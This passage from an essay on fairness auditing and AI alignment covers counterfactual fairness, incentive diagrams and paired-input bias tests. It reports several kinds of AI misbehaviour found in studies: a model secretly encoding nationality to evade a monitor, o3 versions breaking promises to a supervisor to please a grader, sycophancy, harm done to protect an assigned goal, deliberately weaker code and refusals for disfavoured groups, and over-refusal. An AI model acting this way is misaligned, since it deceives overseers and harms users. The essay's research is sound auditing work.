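Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, thinks a stronger criticism is that a counterfactually fair prediction does not remove the obstacles an applicant will face later. A student admitted because of such a prediction may still be more likely to fail, and a business owner may still be more likely to default on a loan. Silva responds that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure, for example by helping students transfer to a course that suits their circumstances.

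The most technical dispute is about whether the definition adds anything to demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that every group receive the same distribution of predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it adds very little. In the usual causal models, the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, so predictions based on them will have the same distribution in every group. Conversely, one can take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background factor, and so obtain a predictor that is counterfactually fair by construction. In their experiments, two simple methods that adjust scores within each group did better than three algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. (One of those three merely left out the protected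 attributes, which Silva says is the opposite of what the 2017 paper proposed.)

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the attribute shares no hidden causes with the other features, but shows that demographic parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness even then. Suppose a university scores applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below the average for their own sex. If the scores follow a bell curve, they will have the same distribution for men and women. But a woman near the top of the women's distribution might not have been near the top of the men's if she had been a man. That depends on the correlation between her actual score and the one she would have had, and nobody can observe both.

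Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this difficulty by letting the analyst choose the causal model after seeing the predictor. Silva seems right that this is no longer counterfactual fairness, since the causal model is supposed to describe the applicants. But their construction shows that a company allowed to supply its own causal model can get auditors to certify almost any predictor whose outcomes are equal across groups.

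Demographic parity can also be the wrong standard. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that for Berkeley, if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The university would therefore violate counterfactual fairness because of the overall gap between men and women, even though choice of department accounts for that gap. One can avoid this by counting only the effects of sex along unfair causal paths and excluding the path through choice of department. Kusner and colleagues allow for such path-specific versions of their definition, and Silva notes that these have no simple connection to demographic parity.

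### Response incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) connected counterfactual fairness to AI safety. It added a decision and a utility to a causal model to form a causal influence diagram. The AI system makes the decision on the basis of certain inputs, and its training is meant to maximise the utility. A policy is a rule for making the decision from the inputs, and it responds to a variable if some change to that variable would change the decision. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. "Incentive" here describes the objective and the situation, and does not imply that the system wants anything.

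"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The theorem distinguishes unfairness that a developer may introduce through carelessness from unfairness that a policy must have to be optimal for the objective.

One can often rule out a response incentive from the diagram alone. One first deletes the arrow to the decision from any input that gives the system no useful information beyond the other inputs. A response incentive is then possible only if a chain of arrows still runs from the attribute to the decision. If one does, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers in the model.

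In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and that determines their grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the arrow from gender to the prediction can be removed from the causal diagram, and there is no incentive for the prediction to respond to gender. A policy could still treat men and women differently, but accuracy does not require it. There can be an incentive to respond to race, even though the model never receives it as an input, because race influences the prediction through high school. Removing high school as an input breaks this chain and removes the incentive.

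Removing high school from the model's inputs makes its predictions less accurate. In the example as drawn, the only remaining input is gender, which carries no information about grades, so the model can do no better than predict the average for everyone. The remedy is also fragile. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions while high school is included, but it would once high school is removed, and so would adding any other input that happened to correlate with race.

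For safety, a developer may want a response incentive. A system should respond when somebody presses its shutdown button, and an objective that makes every optimal policy respond is better than one that does not. Everitt and colleagues note two limits to the analysis: it requires knowing the causal structure, and the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is.

### Objectives that ignore some effects

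The same diagrams can show which variables a system would benefit from influencing. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Its posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the recommender has an "instrumental control incentive" over opinions. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, it might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

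*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a way to remove such incentives. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate manipulation. Political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which ones its users should hold. The method uses path-specific effects, the same idea that resolves the Berkeley case. The agent gets credit for the effects of its action on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

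An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is what happens to the delicate part after a. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is some default action, so it evaluates every action as if the delicate part would develop as it does under the default.

In a toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates the value of the short route as if the person were still there, which makes it zero, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. It responds to the person's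 position but has no incentive to change it, and the objective doesn't need an explicit penalty for pushing.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured those that had made their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommenders to influence users' loyalty to the platform. They tried three versions of the method, which scored the recommenders as if preferences had stayed at their starting point, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as much as before. They added less than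 15 per cent to training time.

Preferences still drifted, however, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random. The method removes the incentive to change users' preferences, but a recommender that predicts well will keep showing people the same topics and so strengthen their interest in them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. In their example, a user finds radicalising content the most interesting, so a recommender that serves this user well will do damage even though it has no incentive to radicalise anyone.

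The path-specific effects that the method needs are also hard to measure. Except over a single time step, experiments generally cannot identify them, because one would have to know how events unfold after action a and how, in the same case, they would have shaped the user's opinions after action ā. A simulator with known equations can run both actions on the same case, which is why the method worked on simulated users. For real users, a developer would have to rely on further assumptions, find some way to observe opinions, and make the moral decision about what counts as delicate.

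More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar analysis to language models in *MONA*. They trained a model on each step separately, using the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later, instead of the real later outcomes. They proved that such an agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning does. One of their tests involved a protected attribute. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Nationality helped to predict repayment in this artificial setting, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality secretly in the first step for use in the second. With MONA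 it did not, because the first step was not rewarded for the success of the second.

The researchers add that MONA does not guarantee good behaviour. It removes the incentive to misbehave that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a model that acquired a "character" in some other way may still pursue schemes that its training never rewarded.

### The right objective and the wrong goal

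The incentive theorems all describe policies that are optimal for a stated objective, but a trained network may not be optimal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' performance on a task with the performance their separate abilities should have allowed, and found that most models did not fully use those abilities towards the goal. More seriously, a network can be optimal throughout training and still have learned a goal other than the stated objective.

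In CoinRun's original levels, an agent that always heads right earns the full reward without responding to the coin's position. Since an optimal policy can ignore the coin's position, there is no response incentive on it. Placing the coin at random creates one, because an agent that ignores the coin will now miss some of the reward. The definition of a response incentive therefore identifies what was wrong with the training levels. But the diagram is the same in both cases, with an arrow from the coin's position to the reward. It shows a developer only that an incentive is possible, and the developer would still have to think of checking whether the coin ever moved.

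*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this kind of failure as a theorem. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training includes. If the two goals call for very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A correct objective does not prevent this, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal scores equally well on it in training.

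Their main application is honesty. Suppose developers train a model on an engineer's verdicts about whether code is correct, and every verdict is right. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The answers differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method cannot guarantee an honest model if it doesn't favor some agents over others that do equally well in training. If the engineer's verdicts contain mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will reproduce those mistakes.

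The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. CoinRun and the mazes of Brown and Young suggest that real training methods favor some goals over others. A developer who understood these tendencies well enough could exploit them. Friedl and colleagues also do not rule out methods that look inside the model, and they suggest using interpretability tools to provide some of the feedback.

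Watching the system for longer may not settle the matter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Both the AI and its observers know exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Two in five patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. The observers want to predict which treatment the AI will prefer if a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure.

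The other three fifths have never been at that level, so the AI may believe anything about how they would fare. If it believes that they would all do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0, the success rates are 40 and 80 per cent. If it believes the opposite, the rates are 100 and 20 per cent. The advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, and the observers cannot rule out either choice. They could have done so if the new situation had been common enough in the data. Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when observers can rule out a choice, and prove that observers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

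Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI's goal is known, so all this uncertainty comes from its beliefs. An observer who must also guess the goal faces more uncertainty.

One can at least measure how well a suspected goal explains what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the system's actions with those of an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with an adjustable degree of competence. The score is how much better this agent predicts the actions than a random guess does. A mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

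The measure depends on which goals researchers test, so a system may score low only because nobody tested the right one. It also applies only to the situations in which researchers have observed the system. In CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would receive the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell a true goal from a spurious one by changing the situation and seeing which still predicts behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

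Causal diagrams can help to plan such changes. If "reach the end" replaces the reward in the CoinRun diagram, moving the coin should not alter the agent's route, but moving the end of the level should. An auditor can work out how the agent would behave under each suspected goal, then look for a change that would lead to different behaviour. The usual objections to counterfactuals have little force in a game, because the program supplies the equations and anyone can move the coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used similar controlled changes to test a language-model agent. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that resembled a goal affected its behaviour.

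## Paired-input tests on language models

Economists ran controlled tests on employers long before anyone ran them on language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented résumés, giving each a name common among either White or Black Americans. Résumés with White names drew 50 per cent more calls. The researchers had matched the résumés in other respects, so qualifications could not explain the gap.

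In a paired-input test, a model takes the employer's place and judges résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. This is narrower than a test of counterfactual fairness, because it changes the name but not the applicant's school or jobs. The test can show that a model reacts to the name, but a model that marks applicants down for the schools open to them may still pass. However, the auditor does not have to defend a causal model of the applicant's life.

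### A search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks chose the features to vary (names and colleges) by hand. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose them. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

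For each task, the researchers grouped similar inputs into ten clusters and took three inputs from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposed concepts that might sway a model, such as an applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It also wrote instructions for adding each concept to a text and for removing it. A second model followed the instructions to produce two versions of an input, and the model under test wrote out its reasoning before deciding on each version. Testing began with about 200 inputs per concept, and this number doubled at each stage. Testing stopped early if an effect was already clear or had almost no chance of becoming significant.

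The researchers were looking for influences that a model does not acknowledge, so they had another language model read the chain of thought wherever the two decisions differed. They dropped a concept if the reasoning cited it as a justification in more than 30 per cent of these cases. They had already removed concepts that the tested model often cited on unedited inputs.

In one pair, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan. When the text described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and denied the loan. When the text described the applicant as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

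### Counting the changed decisions

Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. To check whether such a gap could be chance, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose, with invented counts, that out of 2,500 pairs the model approves only the minority-religion version in 224 and only the majority-religion version in 131. The gap is 93 out of 2,500, or 3.7 points. If religion made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The test statistic is

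(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 24.4 less than once in a million. At the one-in-twenty threshold, an audit of 100 irrelevant concepts would raise about five false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided that threshold by the number of concepts they tested. For 100 concepts, this raises the required value from 3.84 to about 12.

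Pairing makes the test more sensitive. With these counts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. Two unrelated sets of 2,500 applications, with about half approved, would give an interval nearly twice as wide. (A third of the intervals that Arcuschin and colleagues report include zero, but their method of calculating them ignores the pairing, so this is less worrying than it looks.)

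The model's answers contain some randomness, so a decision can change even when the text stays the same. The 131 changes in the other direction therefore don't necessarily show that the model sometimes disfavors people for belonging to a minority religion. But the test detects only an average tendency. If formal writing helped lawyers and hurt builders equally often, the changes would cancel out and the statistic would be close to zero.

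### What swayed the models

Across the three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unacknowledged biases, with effects of between 1.5 and 6 points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group, the same directions that Karvonen and Marks had found. Among the new results, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal English (by 3.3 and 4.4 points) and when the applicant seemed proficient in English (by 3.5 and 4.8 points). QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4 points, although the job description did not mention languages. An auditor working from a list of protected attributes would probably not have tested the tone of a loan application. Users of the method must still judge whether tone is an improper reason to refuse a loan.

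To test how many biases the method misses, the researchers used instructions to give a Gemma model 40 different secret biases. The method detected 34 of them and got the direction right each time. However, it can only find biases that o3 proposes.

A model can also do well on this test if its biases appear in its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unacknowledged biases in university admissions, but its reasoning mentioned applicants' likely minority status in 67.5 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Moving a job candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the method discarded this effect because the model's reasoning cited it. Discarding such effects makes sense if the aim is to supplement chain-of-thought monitoring, but an auditor who wants to know everything that influences a decision should keep them.

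### Edits that change too much

A changed decision is evidence that a concept affected it only if the two versions of the input differ in nothing else that matters. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check for other differences, and it rejected 235 of 556 concepts, including 65 per cent of those for hiring. One edit was supposed to vary only the prestige of an applicant's university, but it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower qualification from a community college. Edits meant to make applicants seem older also gave them longer careers, and edits meant to shorten résumés also removed achievements. A more careful editor could have kept the level of the degree constant, but nobody can make a résumé much shorter without leaving out something an employer might want to know.

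Fully validating an edit requires knowing how the text would have read if the feature really had been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *LIBERTy*, that supplies such texts. They wrote causal models for job applicants' personal statements, interviews with nurses about workplace violence, and forum posts about symptoms. In the model for personal statements, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through other features, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o turned each set of features into a text, using a fixed template and an invented persona. To create the counterfactual, the researchers changed one feature, recalculated everything it affects, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

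They used these pairs to grade methods of estimating how much each feature influences a model. Estimates based on a language model's edits of the original text ranked two changes correctly by influence 49 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method searched existing texts for one that was similar to the original but had the other value of the feature, and it was right 74 per cent of the time.

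Name-swapping tests may still be useful despite this result. The benchmark's counterfactuals include the wider effects of a feature, which a paired-input test leaves out on purpose. An edit that changed only a name could score badly on the benchmark and still show whether a model reacts to names. But narrow edits don't fully explain the poor score, because the instructions to the editing model allowed features downstream of the change to vary. Toker and colleagues think the edits reflected the editing model's assumptions about what would change, which did not match the process that had generated the texts.

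Similar edits had done well on an earlier benchmark, where people had written the reference texts by making small edits. So an edited pair can look right to a human checker and still give a misleading estimate of a feature's full effect. *LIBERTy* avoids this problem because its creators invented the causal process, but no one can do that for real résumés.

### Helpfulness or approval?

Moving the coin in CoinRun was also a paired test. It worked because the experimenters knew that training had confounded the coin with the end of the level, and the game let them move one without the other. Even then, a low score might only mean that the agent could not cope with the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks for this by also scoring agents on the unintended goal, and concludes that they could still pursue it.

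Such a pair is harder to design for an assistant whose post-training rewarded answers that people liked. The assistant may have learned to help people or to win their approval. Both aims lead to the same answer in most conversations, but they lead to different answers when the user is wrong. A model that abandons a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake is sycophantic. The simplest paired test of sycophancy changes whose opinion the model is asked to judge. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes one such test from the Syco-Bench benchmark, which measures how much more a model favours an idea when it comes from the user than from someone else.

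In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the source of a claim and its audience. They gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed a professor or a textbook far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

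To isolate the effect of approval, the researchers then kept the user's mistaken belief in the prompt and changed only whether the answer would go to the user, who could respond, or to a private grader. The user's belief had about the same effect in both versions. The models could answer questions about the audience and use that information in a separate task where points depended on it, so they had not simply ignored it.

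Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes mostly from giving a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the models agree to please a user who is watching. But training for approval could also have produced a habit of agreeing that persists when the user is absent, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. Because the model was told in both versions that its score depended only on correctness, the comparison also cannot detect a model that aims to please whoever scores it.

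A developer trying to reduce sycophancy who measured only agreement with users could mistake a model's general resistance to suggestions for honesty. In a further test, half of the added claims were correct and would have improved the model's answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. In two small open models, setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero also made the models less likely to accept good corrections.

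An auditor therefore needs a standard for when a model should agree with a user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes one in a test called SycoDrift. The test labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness, so agreeing with a sound claim does not count as a fault.

These tests can also mislead when an edit changes more than one thing. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, reported that models give in more often when a user objects before they answer than when the user objects afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also named one. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the rate at which the model followed the user by 48.9 points. With naming held constant,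 the rate was 33.1 points lower for early objections than for late ones. SycEval's result reversed in three of the five conditions they tested, all with small open models.

The placement of an instruction about answer format can change how often a model gives in to a user's objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy also varies with social cues in the prompt, such as distress or a wish for validation, and warns that tests with a single neutral prompt may understate the problem.

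### Changing what a model believes

Testing whether a model aims to please its grader requires a different pair of inputs. In reinforcement learning, the grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a pair that distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader and the developers.

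The researchers trained the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the statement, or might take it for a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse.

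The documents must give the authorities opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one authority's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership did too, and adopted it.

If R(G, D′) is how often the first copy shows a behaviour that the grader rewards and the developers oppose, and R(G′, D) is how often the second copy shows it with those preferences swapped, the measure is

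Δ = logit R(G, D′) − logit R(G′, D)

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit scale keeps gaps comparable when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time. Δ was about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. The late version már broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before reading any documents,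 so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The model's tendency to side with the grader on neutral matters of coding style also grew during training, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

The researchers also tested the method on models whose goals they knew. They had trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that it still leaned towards users more than the original model did. That explanation is plausible, but an auditor who did not know the right answer would have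 drawn the wrong conclusion.

This is the closest thing to a matched-résumé experiment for a goal, and it shows that such experiments are possible when researchers already have a specific goal to test for. Højmark and colleagues suspected from the start that models were responding to the grader, because models had already written about graders in their reasoning. The method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, since both would produce the same gap.

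### One decision and many steps

The effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals does not mean that the model is trying to direct money to religious minorities. A model with that goal would also pursue it in other ways when it could, for instance by inviting more applications from minority districts if it ran the bank's advertising too. A test that only covers loan decisions cannot distinguish this goal from a simple bias in judgement.

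When an agent takes many steps, comparing two runs step by step soon becomes uninformative. Once the runs diverge, the agent faces different situations, and later differences may have little to do with the feature that the auditor changed. Identical actions can also mean different things. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. An agent that chooses option 2 both times has switched from caution to courage, although its output is the same. The paper proposes comparing actions by a description of their meaning, which an expert or another language model supplies. The choice of description matters, because one based on courage would miss a change in honesty.

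An auditor can instead compare how whole runs end, and McNemar's test works for that too. But some runs may end without reaching the decision that the auditor cares about. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this by giving one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a goal that it could preserve only by doing harm. They presented the same conflict as a choice between two one-word answers, as a scenario with all the facts stated, and as a simulated mailbox that the model had to search for the facts.

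The researchers split the rate of harmful actions into two factors: the share of runs in which the model either did the harm or refused, and the share of those runs in which it did the harm. In the multi-step settings, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model did neither. The model did harm less often when it had to discover more for itself. Short versions of the conflicts still roughly predicted which ones would remain the riskiest after the researchers added a fictional setting. An auditor could use such short tests to decide where to run longer ones.

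Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 runs reach a decision and 15 of those end in harm. The overall rate of harm is 15 per cent, but the rate among runs that reach a decision is 75 per cent. A more capable model with the same tendency to choose harm would get through the mailbox more often, so its overall rate could rise from 15 towards 75 per cent.

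## Disparate impact testing: comparing behaviour across groups and situations

Testing for disparate impact requires only a record of a system's decisions and of the group each person belongs to, whereas a paired-input test requires an auditor who can edit an application and resubmit it. The method comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that hiring requirements that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Because the method doesn't require proof of intent, it ought to suit AI systems, whose intentions (if they have any) are hard to establish.

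### The four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Dividing the lower selection rate (40 per cent) by the higher (60 per cent) gives 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer who interviews three of five White applicants and two of five Black applicants also gets 0.67, but one different decision would have made the rates equal.

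The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.5, but the rejection rates of 98 and 99 per cent have a ratio of 0.99. This matters for alignment because models usually behave well. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of conversations on one subject and 99 per cent on another passes the four-fifths rule, although it misbehaves ten times as often on the second. An alignment auditor should therefore compare rates of misbehaviour.

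### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't show whether decisions were right. For that, fairness researchers often use error rates or calibration. Software that predicts reoffending can rate someone high risk who does not reoffend (a false positive) or rate someone low risk who does (a false negative). It has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. It is calibrated if people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

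In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a prominent program of this kind, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White ones. COMPAS was nevertheless calibrated, as Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Both can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
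|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| High risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 250, of whom 150 reoffend (60%) |
| Low risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 750, of whom 150 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A high rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, so the ratings are calibrated. But people who do not reoffend get a high rating more than twice as often in group A as in group B.

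The software's makers could instead set both error rates to 25 per cent in both groups. The software would then give a high rating to 450 people in group A, of whom 300 would reoffend, and to 400 in group B, of whom 225 would. A high rating would mean a 67 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and a 56 per cent chance in group B.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

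FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − FNR)

If v and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the high ratings are always right. Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. The same year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. They showed that the conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

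The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that refuses harmful requests. Suppose A and B are two topics, "reoffend" means that a request is harmful, and "high risk" means that the model refuses it. The model then wrongly refuses 33 per cent of harmless requests about topic A and 14 per cent of those about topic B, although a refusal is equally likely to be right on either topic. The difference may only reflect how common harmful requests are on each topic, so an auditor needs to know those rates before inferring anything about the model's goals, such as that it has learned an aversion to topic A.

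### A million groups

A system can treat every group on an auditor's list equally and still treat a combination of them very badly. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants from each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. If it hires only the Black men and White women, each race and each sex has a hiring rate of 50 per cent, so both impact ratios are 1, but no Black woman or White man gets a job. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering".

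Checking every combination of features soon becomes impossible. Twenty yes-or-no features define 2²⁰ (1,048,576) groups, so a dataset of a million people has less than one person per group on average. Kearns and colleagues instead trained a second model to search among groups defined by fairly simple rules for one that the first model treats unusually badly. They proved that finding the worst such group is computationally hard in general, although standard learning algorithms can often find bad ones.

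Their measure multiplies the disparity by the size of the group, so a very small group counts for little. This makes sense in fairness testing, where a handful of people can look badly treated by chance. It is less suitable for detecting a misgeneralized goal, which might affect behaviour only in rare situations and do great harm there. An auditor of a language model also has no fixed set of features for defining groups. The groups could be based on topics, languages, users' occupations or available tools, and automated searches for odd features of prompts can suggest others.

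### Code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) compared a model's misbehaviour across topics in this way. The American cybersecurity company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's request. The versions named different customers and places, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times and had another language model grade the security of the code. The grading model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 responses that a person also graded.

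When given no such details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent. This difference would not be flagged under the four-fifths rule if the rule were applied to the rates of acceptable code, which were 81 and 72.8 per cent, because their ratio is 0.90, above the threshold of 0.8.

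Every version of the prompt used the same 50 tasks, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. They might explain a similar difference in records of ordinary use, because people who write software for industrial control systems may ask for help with harder tasks than people who build websites.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The model answered each version of the prompt 250 times. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses and the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. Among 120 comparisons, one would expect three or four such gaps even if none of the details mattered. The wider pattern is more convincing. Mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, and a smaller version of the model often showed stronger effects. DeepSeek-R1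 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. It sometimes planned the task in detail in its reasoning just before refusing.

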